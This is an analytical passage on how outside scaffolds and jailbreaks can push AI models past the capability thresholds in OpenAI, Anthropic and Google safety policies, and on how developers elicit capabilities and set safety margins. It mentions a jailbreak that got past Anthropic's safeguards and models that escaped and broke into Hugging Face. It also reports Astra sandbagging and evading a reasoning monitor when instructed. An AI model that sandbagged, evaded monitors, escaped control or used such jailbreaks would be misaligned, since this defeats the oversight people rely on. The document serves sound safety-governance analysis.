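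If those tests are right, the jailbreak was a but-for cause of Fable 5 giving the answer, since the safeguards would otherwise have blocked it. But neither Fable 5 nor the jailbreak was a but-for cause of the fact that an attacker could get the answer, because other models would have supplied it. The government may have worried less about these particular flaws than about the safeguards, since a method that gets past them for a minor task might also work for a serious one. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would allow a wide range of harmful uses.

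Anthropic listed the models in the comparison but did not describe the scaffold or prompts it used with them. This matters because finding a flaw in a large program is much harder than confirming one after someone has pointed to the right file. A weaker model might therefore match Fable 5 with that help and fail without it.

The government lifted the order in stages. On 26 June it approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations, and on 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the restrictions on both models. *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) reported that the department had imposed the restrictions over concerns that the models were vulnerable to jailbreaking. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributed their removal to safeguards Anthropic had added. According to Riegler and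 colleagues, the release also came with conditions on detecting security risks, working on common standards and reporting malicious activity.

The main new safeguard was a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities, answers instead. That makes sense if the purpose is to withhold only what Fable 5 can do and other models can't.

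Riegler and colleagues cite the episode as evidence for their view of capability, because the finding concerned a model with a particular prompt and task, but the order restricted the model itself. They also say the two sides had no shared way to measure how much the jailbreak added to what public models could already do.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic began work on such a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early draft in July 2026. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. As Anthropic explains, the rating combines four criteria:

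- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Output that is often wrong scores lower, because the attacker still needs an expert to sort it.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
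- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

The scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak had produced a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if no fix was available in the near term. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak rates 0 overall. The finding in the Amazon report would rate 0 for this reason, if Anthropic's account of it is right.

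The baseline changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. If no other tool could find the flaw then, the jailbreak would be serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would score zero.

A different choice of baseline could reverse the verdict on a jailbreak. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring uplift by dividing what people achieve with an AI model by what they achieve without AI, using web search and other ordinary resources. If people find 2 flaws without AI and 10 with the model, the uplift is 5. If they find none without AI, the ratio is infinite, which the paper would treat as a warning that the model makes a new kind of harm possible. Anthropic's baseline includes other AI models. If people find 9 flaws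 with a weaker public model, the uplift over that baseline is only about 1.1. The first ratio measures what AI as a whole adds, and the second measures what this model adds to AI that is already available. A regulator deciding whether to suspend one model needs the second, but a long series of models could each add little by that measure while the total danger kept growing.

The scale also takes scaffolds into account. As Riegler and colleagues describe it, a jailbreak scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result in a reasonable time, "in an equivalent harness" and without extra expert help. If reaching 80% in the running example required a jailbreak, and the old model is the best public alternative, the fair comparison is with the old model's 30% in the new scaffold, a difference of 50 points. Using the old model's 10% in the plain scaffold would make the difference 70 points,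 but 20 of those are points the old model also gains from the new scaffold.

Comparing two models in the same scaffold isolates the difference between the models, but it hides what the scaffold contributes. If someone published a scaffold that raised every public model to 80%, a jailbreak that brought another model to 80% would show no capability gain, even though attackers in general had become far more dangerous. Detecting that change requires testing the same model in the old scaffold and the new one.

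Anthropic stands to benefit from a scale that would probably have given a score of zero to the finding that took its models offline. Riegler and colleagues considered it an open question whether the draft would become a standard independent of any one company. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that it covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

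## What it means for a threshold to be crossed

In the running example, the capability threshold is a score of 50% on one test. Most thresholds that leading developers publish instead describe in words what a person could do with the AI's help, or what the AI could do alone, and people at the company decide whether a model has reached that point. Whether an outside firm's score of 80% puts a model over the threshold therefore depends on the threshold's wording, the scaffold the developer promised to test with, and what the developer promised to do about models it has already released.

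OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have such a policy. These began as voluntary promises, but California and the European Union now expect the largest developers to publish something similar, and OpenAI has written a second document for that purpose.

### From a test score to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

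Testing starts with automated evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or attack exercises by human experts. It then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

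The 50% in the running example is like one of these indicative thresholds. The capability threshold behind it would be OpenAI's High level for cyber. A model reaches that level if it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting the kinds of flaws that matter in real operations. A score of 80% would be strong evidence that the model had reached it, but the group could still decide that the test was much easier than attacking a real network.

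OpenAI has also acted on a suspicion that a model had crossed a threshold. In August 2026 it was developing a model called Astra. After a few days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyber. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Further tests led it to confirm the Critical rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

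Anthropic once had a formal rule to the same effect. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company would treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. Under such a rule, a credible outside report of 80% would put pressure on the developer before anyone repeated the test, because the developer could no longer easily show that its model was below the threshold. But the rule only helps if the developer reopens its assessment, and the policies are weakest on when it must do so.

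### Model or system

Whether the developer made a mistake could depend on whether the threshold describes a model or a system. If it describes a model, a new scaffold can only reveal that the model was already over the threshold, which means the developer's test missed something. If it describes a system, the crossing happens when somebody combines the model and scaffold, and the developer's earlier result may have been correct at the time.

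None of the three companies makes the choice clearly. OpenAI defines its High levels by what "the model" can do, but its Critical level for cyber refers to "a tool-augmented model" that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A model can also reach the Critical level for biology if someone can connect it to laboratory equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish. When OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating, it described what the model could do "with the right tools and access". A capability that depends on tools therefore counts towards the threshold, but OpenAI doesn't specify whose tools.

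Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, states its thresholds mainly in terms of "AI systems". One covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. This wording seems broad enough to include a model in someone else's scaffold. But Anthropic explains its threshold for novel weapons by what a well-funded team could do "using the model", and its threshold for automated research by what "our models" could do, so it probably didn't choose the word "systems" to settle who is accountable for outside scaffolds.

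Version 3.4 also has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its thresholds cover known and novel chemical or biological weapons, AI that could sabotage high-stakes work, and AI that could automate research. Version 2.2 had no cyber threshold either, but it listed cyber operations as a capability for ongoing assessment. The running example therefore falls outside Anthropic's thresholds. But the safeguards at issue in the June export-control dispute were largely there to stop cyberattacks, so Anthropic does not ignore the risk.

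Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a Critical Capability Level as a point at which "models or systems" may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and then describes each level as the minimum set of capabilities "a model must possess" to cause that harm. A model reaches the cyber level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

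Google does attribute the capability to the whole system in one case. It expects AI to accelerate AI research through models built into workflows, "rather than the model alone", and treats this as a reason not to require the most expensive security for the model's weights at that level. The reasoning holds if outsiders can't easily build equivalent workflows, because a thief who took only the weights would then lack them. But for hacking, outsiders have built very good ones.

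### The scaffold in the developer's own tests

OpenAI makes the most specific promise about scaffolds. Its tests are supposed to approximate what an attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI says it uses the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". If it plans to release the weights, it should also test what further training could add, because outsiders could then do that training themselves.

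A bare loop with a command line would fall short of this standard if a better hacking scaffold was already public. The standard doesn't cover a scaffold that appears after the tests, and it is unclear whether it covers one an attacker has built and kept private. OpenAI deals with these gaps by treating any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It says it accounts for the uncertainty but doesn't quantify the margin it leaves.

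Google looks further ahead, saying it will "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding", extra computing power and other additions to assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model". Testers must therefore predict what others will build as well as use what exists. The words "seek" and "appropriate" weaken this commitment by leaving Google to judge how hard to try. Google also concedes that others may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than it puts into assessing the risk, and concludes that its evaluations should be conservative.

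Anthropic's policy used to be specific too. Under version 2.2, Anthropic tested models without their safety training and considered what a realistic attacker could add through "scaffolding, finetuning, and expert prompting". It had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless there were surprising advances in "widely accessible" enhancements, meaning methods that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or much custom infrastructure. Testers also had to forecast informally how far scores might rise with better methods before the next full round of tests.

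That standard would have covered a volunteer's scaffold on a public website. It is less clear that the standard would have covered AgentFlow, whose search needed a large computing cluster. But once somebody publishes the scaffold that such a search produces, a group with far fewer resources can use it.

In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish its evaluations and reasoning, but it promises nothing about the scaffolds used in tests. It says that AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, so it prefers to require a strong overall argument for safety. It admits that one company's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's. The new approach lets Anthropic adopt better tests without rewriting its policy, but a critic who thinks Anthropic tested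 a model in too weak a scaffold can no longer point to a broken promise.

According to the change log in Anthropic's policy, the company's earlier method included a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the buffer with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers and estimate future gains informally, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

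These companies all aim to test models at full strength. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the usual parts of such policies and describes it as an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate what the model can do. That intention alone doesn't specify which scaffold to use, and most of the disagreement in a case like the running example would be about that choice.

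### Triggers for a new assessment

OpenAI promises to watch for changes in elicitation techniques and to "reassess our evaluations as needed". A third-party scaffold is such a change. However, a promise to reassess the evaluations doesn't clearly commit OpenAI to rerunning them on every model it has released, and "as needed" leaves the timing to the company.

A separate list gives examples of what needs a full assessment. It includes new frontier models, agents that substantially advance the frontier, and significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as allowing customers to train it further or releasing its weights. These are all things OpenAI does itself. OpenAI might well need a new assessment if it added the new scaffold from the running example to its own product, but nothing on the list would clearly apply if another firm sold the same scaffold to the same customers.

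The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May 2026 and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The newer document also covers less severe harms, including risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and has more definite triggers. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The document's examples include a serious incident, further training, and a material increase in risk from the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems".

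Whether that phrase covers an outside scaffold depends on how one reads it. The scaffold is not an integration into OpenAI's systems, but running a model inside it is a use of the model. The examples aren't exhaustive, so a published score of 80% could be reasonable grounds by itself.

OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. The exception for unchanged capabilities raises the same difficulty as the thresholds. If OpenAI took it to refer only to the weights, it could skip the update even when an outsider's scaffold had materially changed what the model could do.

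Google does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It assesses a later version again if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes that this could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google normally checks for such changes after it has trained the model further. A third-party scaffold doesn't create a new version of the model, so it doesn't trigger this process. Google may still run its tests more often if the pace of progress suggests that its safety buffer is too small, and it may revise its risk assessments based on monitoring after release.

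Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had the clearest trigger. It required a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had one. A model could qualify through a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which combines the computing used in training with improvements in method, or through six months' worth of accumulated improvements in elicitation. A footnote gave agent scaffolding as an example of such improvements. The policy applied to existing models as well as new ones, so Anthropic could have to test a model again because time had passed, even if it had changed nothing. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no way to measure the improvements more precisely.

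Version 3.4 does not include that trigger. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. Between reports, it also publishes an analysis of any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and of any model in internal use that it finds poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. An outside scaffold meets neither condition, so Anthropic would normally not cover it until the next Risk Report.

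The change makes little difference to timing. Suppose a scaffold appears the day after Anthropic finishes an assessment under version 2.2. The next assessment would be due after six months, and Anthropic aimed to finish it within about another month. Under version 3.4, a Risk Report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report can follow six months later. A scaffold that just missed the cut-off might therefore also wait about seven months. However, Anthropic dropped the promise to run a full set of tests at that point. A Risk Report must discuss the evidence about each model, but this could come from tests in an older scaffold.

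The table compares the policies on the points that matter most for an outside scaffold.

| Policy | What the threshold describes | Scaffold promised for tests | What prompts another look after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Mostly the model, with tools at some Critical levels | The best available at the time | Better elicitation techniques, "as needed"; OpenAI's own changes to how it offers the model |
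| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Mostly the model, with tools at some top tiers | None specified | Grounds to think the risk is no longer acceptable; a check every six months |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | An ability, such as helping someone make a weapon | What a realistic attacker could use | Six months of accumulated elicitation gains |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Mainly "AI systems" | None specified | A Risk Report every three to six months |
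| Google, version 3.1 | "Models or systems" | Scaffolding suited to systems others will probably build | A more capable version of the model; monitoring after release |

### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the early evidence about Astra and the July incident in which its escaped models broke into Hugging Face.

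OpenAI announced the same day that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a developer can underestimate a model running on its own computers, it can also underestimate what the model will do in a third-party scaffold.

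The Astra case also gave an early sign of how much room for interpretation the existing text leaves. Version 2 calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level on 7 August, it paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. It may have reasoned that a model it merely suspected of being Critical did not require a complete halt.

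The changes that eWeek described in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) mostly concern OpenAI's own research and include stricter sandboxes, tighter limits on network access and continuous monitoring. In September, OpenAI set out guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* for the evidence it should have before continuing a major training run, and said it was working on a framework to formalise them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, also covers protection against misuse after external release. An explicit rule on outside scaffolds would fit naturally into the rewritten framework, since OpenAI already accepts in version 2 that better scaffolds will keep appearing.

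### The running example under three policies

Suppose the developer in the running example is OpenAI, and it got its 35% result with a plain scaffold. If a better scaffold for hacking was publicly available at the time, OpenAI did not meet its own standard, and accountability is fairly easy to assign. If none was available, it met the standard. When the new scaffold appears months later, OpenAI has to notice it and decide that the tests need repeating. The model scores 80% on the new test, and the Safety Advisory Group will probably conclude that it has reached the High level.

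The Preparedness Framework then requires strong safeguards before deployment, but customers have already been using the model for months. The closest provision is OpenAI's promise to review the safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they "are not working as expected". This may not apply, because the safeguards may be working as expected for the much weaker model OpenAI thought it had. A sensible company would add safeguards anyway, but the framework doesn't set a deadline or specify whether customers keep access in the meantime.

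If the developer is Google, testing with a plain scaffold is hard to defend, even if nothing better existed at the time. Google says it tries to assess the systems that others will probably build, and it was predictable that somebody would add planning and memory to a hacking agent. Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, to warn it that a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment.

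How far the alert threshold sits below the critical level determines which models it catches. With a critical level at 50%, an alert threshold at 45% would have missed this model, and one at 35% or lower would have caught it, so the margin needed to be at least 15 points. But the new scaffold added 45 points, and a margin that large would put the alert at 5%. This would catch any model that the scaffold could lift to 50% by adding 45 points, but nearly every competent model would set it off. If the alert did not go off and Google judged the model to be below every level, the framework would treat its risk as acceptable for release. Google might revise that judgement through its monitoring after the scaffold appeared, but no rule would require it to do so by a certain date.

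The example needs a different threat for Anthropic, because version 3.4 has no cyber threshold. Suppose the test measures help with making a known biological weapon, and Anthropic had judged the model to be below that threshold. The new scaffold produces a system that can give such help. Because the threshold refers to "AI systems", Anthropic would find it hard to argue that the result doesn't count. It should discuss the result in its next Risk Report, including whether it believes a threshold has been crossed and whether the benefits still justify the risk. For this threshold, it also plans to maintain protections including classifiers to block dangerous answers, controls on which users are exempt from them, and continuing work to find jailbreaks.

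The same discovery would have had firmer consequences under version 2.2. Anthropic would have had to upgrade its safeguards unless it could show that the model was still safely below the threshold. If it could not upgrade them immediately, it could have blocked certain responses, sent requests in the affected area to a weaker model, or made its monitoring more sensitive. If those measures weren't enough, Anthropic promised to "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the threshold, though it said this should rarely be necessary.

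A scaffold that works with many companies' models complicates all three cases, because each developer can say that withdrawing its own model would achieve little. The policies allow this argument to varying degrees, with conditions that make it harder to abuse. Google can consider what other public models can do and how well they are protected. OpenAI can lower its required safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the Risk Report if the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

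### What the policies leave open

Somebody first has to notice the scaffold. OpenAI says it monitors the technical landscape, and Google says it tries to learn from monitoring after release. Neither names a source it will check, such as public leaderboards or new hacking tools. The scaffold builder is often the first to know the new score, but a company's safety policy can't by itself oblige an outside firm to report anything. A developer could ask for such reports in its contracts with firms that buy access to its models, but that wouldn't cover a volunteer without a contract or a firm that uses open weights.

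OpenAI lists ways it may learn of a safety incident, including reporting forms, regulators, the press and its own review of activity on and off its platform. A scaffold builder could presumably use one of these to report a dangerous test result. But such a result harms nobody by itself, so OpenAI might not classify it as an incident until someone uses the scaffold in an attack.

The speed of re-testing is just as uncertain. According to METR, developers usually commit to concrete timelines for when and how often to evaluate, which may include testing after deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic set fixed intervals of up to six months for reports or for decisions about whether to update them. Google sets no interval for re-testing a released model. AgentFlow's search took seven days, and an attacker can download a published scaffold in minutes. In the Astra case, however, the developer considered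 the matter urgent, tested the model and reached a provisional conclusion within days. It would therefore be feasible to require at least a preliminary re-test within a few weeks of a credible outside result, though the developer would need a way to filter out exaggerated claims.

The largest gap is in commitments to withdraw a model. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic explicitly promised to take a model out of service if nothing else reduced the risk enough. Version 3.4 has no equivalent, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing deployment to make its models safer even where no specific commitment requires it. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but the document doesn't specify whether this means switching off a model that people already use. Google says only that it may update its safeguards and risk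 assessment. No developer could keep a promise to withdraw a model with open weights, so the assessment before release has to allow for scaffolds that nobody has written yet.

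## What a developer can foresee before release

A developer cannot test its model in scaffolds that don't exist yet. It can use existing methods to draw out as much of the model's capability as possible, estimate how much better methods might add later, and treat a score somewhat below the threshold as a warning. The developer in the running example measured 35% against a threshold of 50%, and an outside firm's scaffold later raised the same model's score to 80%. Whether the developer should have expected a result like that depends on how thoroughly it tested and how much room it left for error.

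### Getting the most out of a model

Evaluators usually begin by removing refusals, because a model that has learned to decline dangerous requests will fail a hacking test by declining, which reveals little about its skill. Developers therefore test a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse, or count refusals as successes. How they treat refusals can decide the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a test of hands-on biological knowledge with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct.

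Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should publish results both without and with safeguards. Results without safeguards estimate what an attacker could do after bypassing them, and results with safeguards indicate how well they work. The researchers think hosted access may be acceptable for a model that has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them. They consider releasing such a model's weights clearly unsafe, because users can then remove the refusals.

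The model also needs good tools and a good scaffold. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) call for the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing, use a command line and see the output, and manage tasks too long to fit in one prompt. The plain scaffold in the running example falls short because it has no way to manage long tasks.

Testers can also help by giving the model more computation per task, either letting it run longer or keeping the best of several attempts. Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, gave it ten long attack scenarios. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average but solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, which is the more relevant result for an attacker who can keep trying.

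Testers with access to the weights can bring out a model's latent abilities with a little further training. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper, found that bringing out an ability the model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one. A single training example was sometimes enough to bring out an existing ability.

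These results suggest that a developer can check for hacking ability by training the model very briefly and measuring its hacking score. If the score rises sharply, the model probably had the ability already, and an outsider might reach it with a scaffold instead of training. If the score does not rise, the developer has some reassurance about the model, but much less about abilities that a scaffold's own tools would supply, since both papers studied training and not scaffolds.

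Finally, experts can write better prompts and study the failed runs. METR's guidelines have testers improve the scaffold on one set of tasks and then measure the model on another. They sort the failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that works on nearly any task. For example, a bug cuts off the instructions, or the model gives up with most of its budget left. Testers fix these or count the run as a success.
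- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. The model might misunderstand a technical concept or lose track of information during a long task. Testers try to cure these on the practice tasks, but any that remain in the final test count as failures.
- **Trade-offs** have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of budget. Testers can patch these in the final test, or do their best on the practice tasks and accept what remains.

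Under METR's guidelines, testers count a model's failure as real even if better software might fix it, as long as that software would take a lot of work to create. An outside firm that does this work can turn some of these failures into successes, even though the developer's testers followed the guidelines correctly. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them.

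### Why the result is a lower bound

A low score after all this effort shows only that one team could not get the model to do better. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because testers have no principled way to know whether they have found the best method of eliciting them. According to Astra's system card, more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs and different scaffolds could bring out behaviour that OpenAI's tests did not show.

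*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research, treats testers as stand-ins for the people who might misuse a model. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might try to use it. If the contractors fail to elicit a dangerous capability, the terrorists probably will too. But no team can stand in for the entire machine-learning research community, which will keep publishing better scaffolds. Redwood Research suggests forecasting those improvements and repeating the tests as they arrive, which is most useful while the developer still hosts the model.

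In the running example, the customer only had to obtain a scaffold from a firm more skilled than the developer's testers, and did not need that level of skill itself.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI then told it to avoid detection as well, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of those made by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it sandbags unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did.

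One way to check the testers is to train a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, then see whether testers without the password can recover the hidden ability. Redwood Research points out that this check works only for abilities the researchers already know how to bring out, so it can't show how much better a future scaffold might do.

Tests can also overstate ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. A high score therefore does not always show how well the model could attack unfamiliar software.

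### What developers disclose about their tests

OpenAI disclosed most of what an outsider would want to know about its most demanding cyber tests of Astra. It used the standard Codex scaffold at a high reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 sub-agents. The targets included a widely used web browser. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some production security measures. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

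OpenAI's experts supervised these runs for safety and were not allowed to give Astra ideas or steer its research. This restriction suits a threshold about what a model can do without human help, but it leaves out much of what a specialist scaffold builder would contribute. Such a builder can write expert knowledge into the prompts and tools in advance, so that the system can then run without a person. Astra met the Critical threshold anyway. If it had narrowly missed, the lack of a test in a purpose-built hacking scaffold would have been a serious gap.

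Test results also depend on access settings. OpenAI noted that some of Astra's published cyber results came from Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders, rather than the default product. According to the system card, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under the default safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. The lower figure shows how well the safeguards worked, not what the model could do.

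Small details about budgets can change how a result should be read. On the security benchmark CyberGym-E2E, lifting a cap raised another Claude model's score by about 27 points. Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 six days after publishing it on 28 May, replacing "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in one section.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has also tested recent models. Riegler and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The seven failures might reflect the limits of the model, the scaffold or the budget. Without knowing the scaffold and budget used, readers cannot easily judge how often the same model would succeed in a better scaffold.

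### Which version to test

Critics say developers do not test the most capable versions of their models. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, focuses on versions given extra training in a particular dangerous skill, such as designing a new bioweapon. It says that only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and that OpenAI's public reports did not make clear that it was doing so. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies disclose too little for outsiders to tell how far the tests underestimate their models.

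One reader of the essay objected that a model's most capable version doesn't exist yet at release, since people go on fine-tuning it and building scaffolds for it. The author largely agreed, but replied that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either. The reply is persuasive, because a developer has little excuse for ignoring a stronger version it already has, even if it can't be blamed for failing to test scaffolds that don't exist yet.

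Developers' testing has improved in some respects. OpenAI used helpful-only versions of Astra in its tests for the most severe biological risks, and reported the ordinary version's score when it was higher. Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 on running influence campaigns and found it well below the level needed to run one autonomously. But a helpful-only version has only stopped refusing requests, and hasn't had the specialised training that the essay calls for.

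The main argument against testing specialised versions of everything is the time and money it would take. METR hopes that a small, experienced team could complete its recommended elicitation within a month. Training a specialist model for each threat would add to that, although the findings on very small amounts of training suggest that a first attempt need not take much time or money.

### Working out a safety margin

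Testers can't find a model's upper limit, so a developer needs a margin between the measured score and the threshold. *Safety Cases* (2024), which examines how developers could justify claims of safety, says the margin must be large if a developer argues that a model is safe because it can't cause harm, since later advances in scaffolding are hard to rule out.

Suppose the developer expects outside scaffolds to multiply its measured score by a factor *g*. The measured score that should set off an alert is then the threshold divided by *g*:

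alert level = 50% / *g*

With *g* = 2, the alert level is 25%, and the measured 35% exceeds it. With *g* = 1.3, the alert level is 38.5%, and 35% falls below it. The developer's decision therefore depends on whether it expects outsiders to multiply the score by more than 50 / 35, or about 1.43. In the example, they multiplied it by 80 / 35, or about 2.3.

METR (2024) tried to estimate such a factor by running versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks. OpenAI's own training after the initial stage raised the success rate from 5% to 30%, a factor of six. METR then improved the prompts and tools and had the model propose eight actions at each step, with a second model choosing the best. This raised the success rate to 38%, a factor of about 1.3, but the gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to dramatically improve a model that has already been competently trained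 as an agent.

The experiment probably underestimates what a determined outsider could add today. METR left many obvious techniques untried, lacked full access to the weights, and used tasks that had little to do with dangerous abilities. But METR also chose tasks whose difficulty was likely to show differences between these agents, which may have inflated the gains.

The table applies the formula to METR's result and to some of the scaffold comparisons described earlier.

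| Comparison | *g* | Alert level | Does 35% trip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, minimal to elaborate scaffold | 1.02 | 49% | No |
| METR's improvements to its GPT-4 agent | 1.27 | 39% | No |
| Spatial biology, Claude Code to specialised scaffold | 1.28 | 39% | No |
| Spatial biology, basic to specialised scaffold | 1.61 | 31% | Yes |
| CORE-Bench, hard tasks, GPT-4o | 3.2 | 16% | Yes |
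| Command-line tasks, lowest to highest ranked scaffold | 4 | 13% | Yes |

The two spatial biology rows have the same specialised scaffold as their endpoint and differ only in the starting scaffold. A developer that tests in a basic scaffold needs a larger margin than one that tests in a good general scaffold. The developer in the running example used a basic scaffold, so it had little reason to assume a factor as low as 1.3.

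A developer could estimate *g* by comparing the score each of its older models had at release with the best score anyone later got from that model. METR similarly recommends asking a second team to try to beat the first team's result, and later comparing the projected performance with what agents actually achieve. Results from private scaffolds would be missing from the data, so the estimate would tend to be low.

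Multiplication is a crude way to model the gain. It can produce impossible results, since doubling 60% gives 120%. It also can't represent an increase from 0%, which the full pipeline that Riegler and colleagues built achieved. A single average factor hides differences between tasks, and the scaffold may help most with the tasks an attacker cares about.

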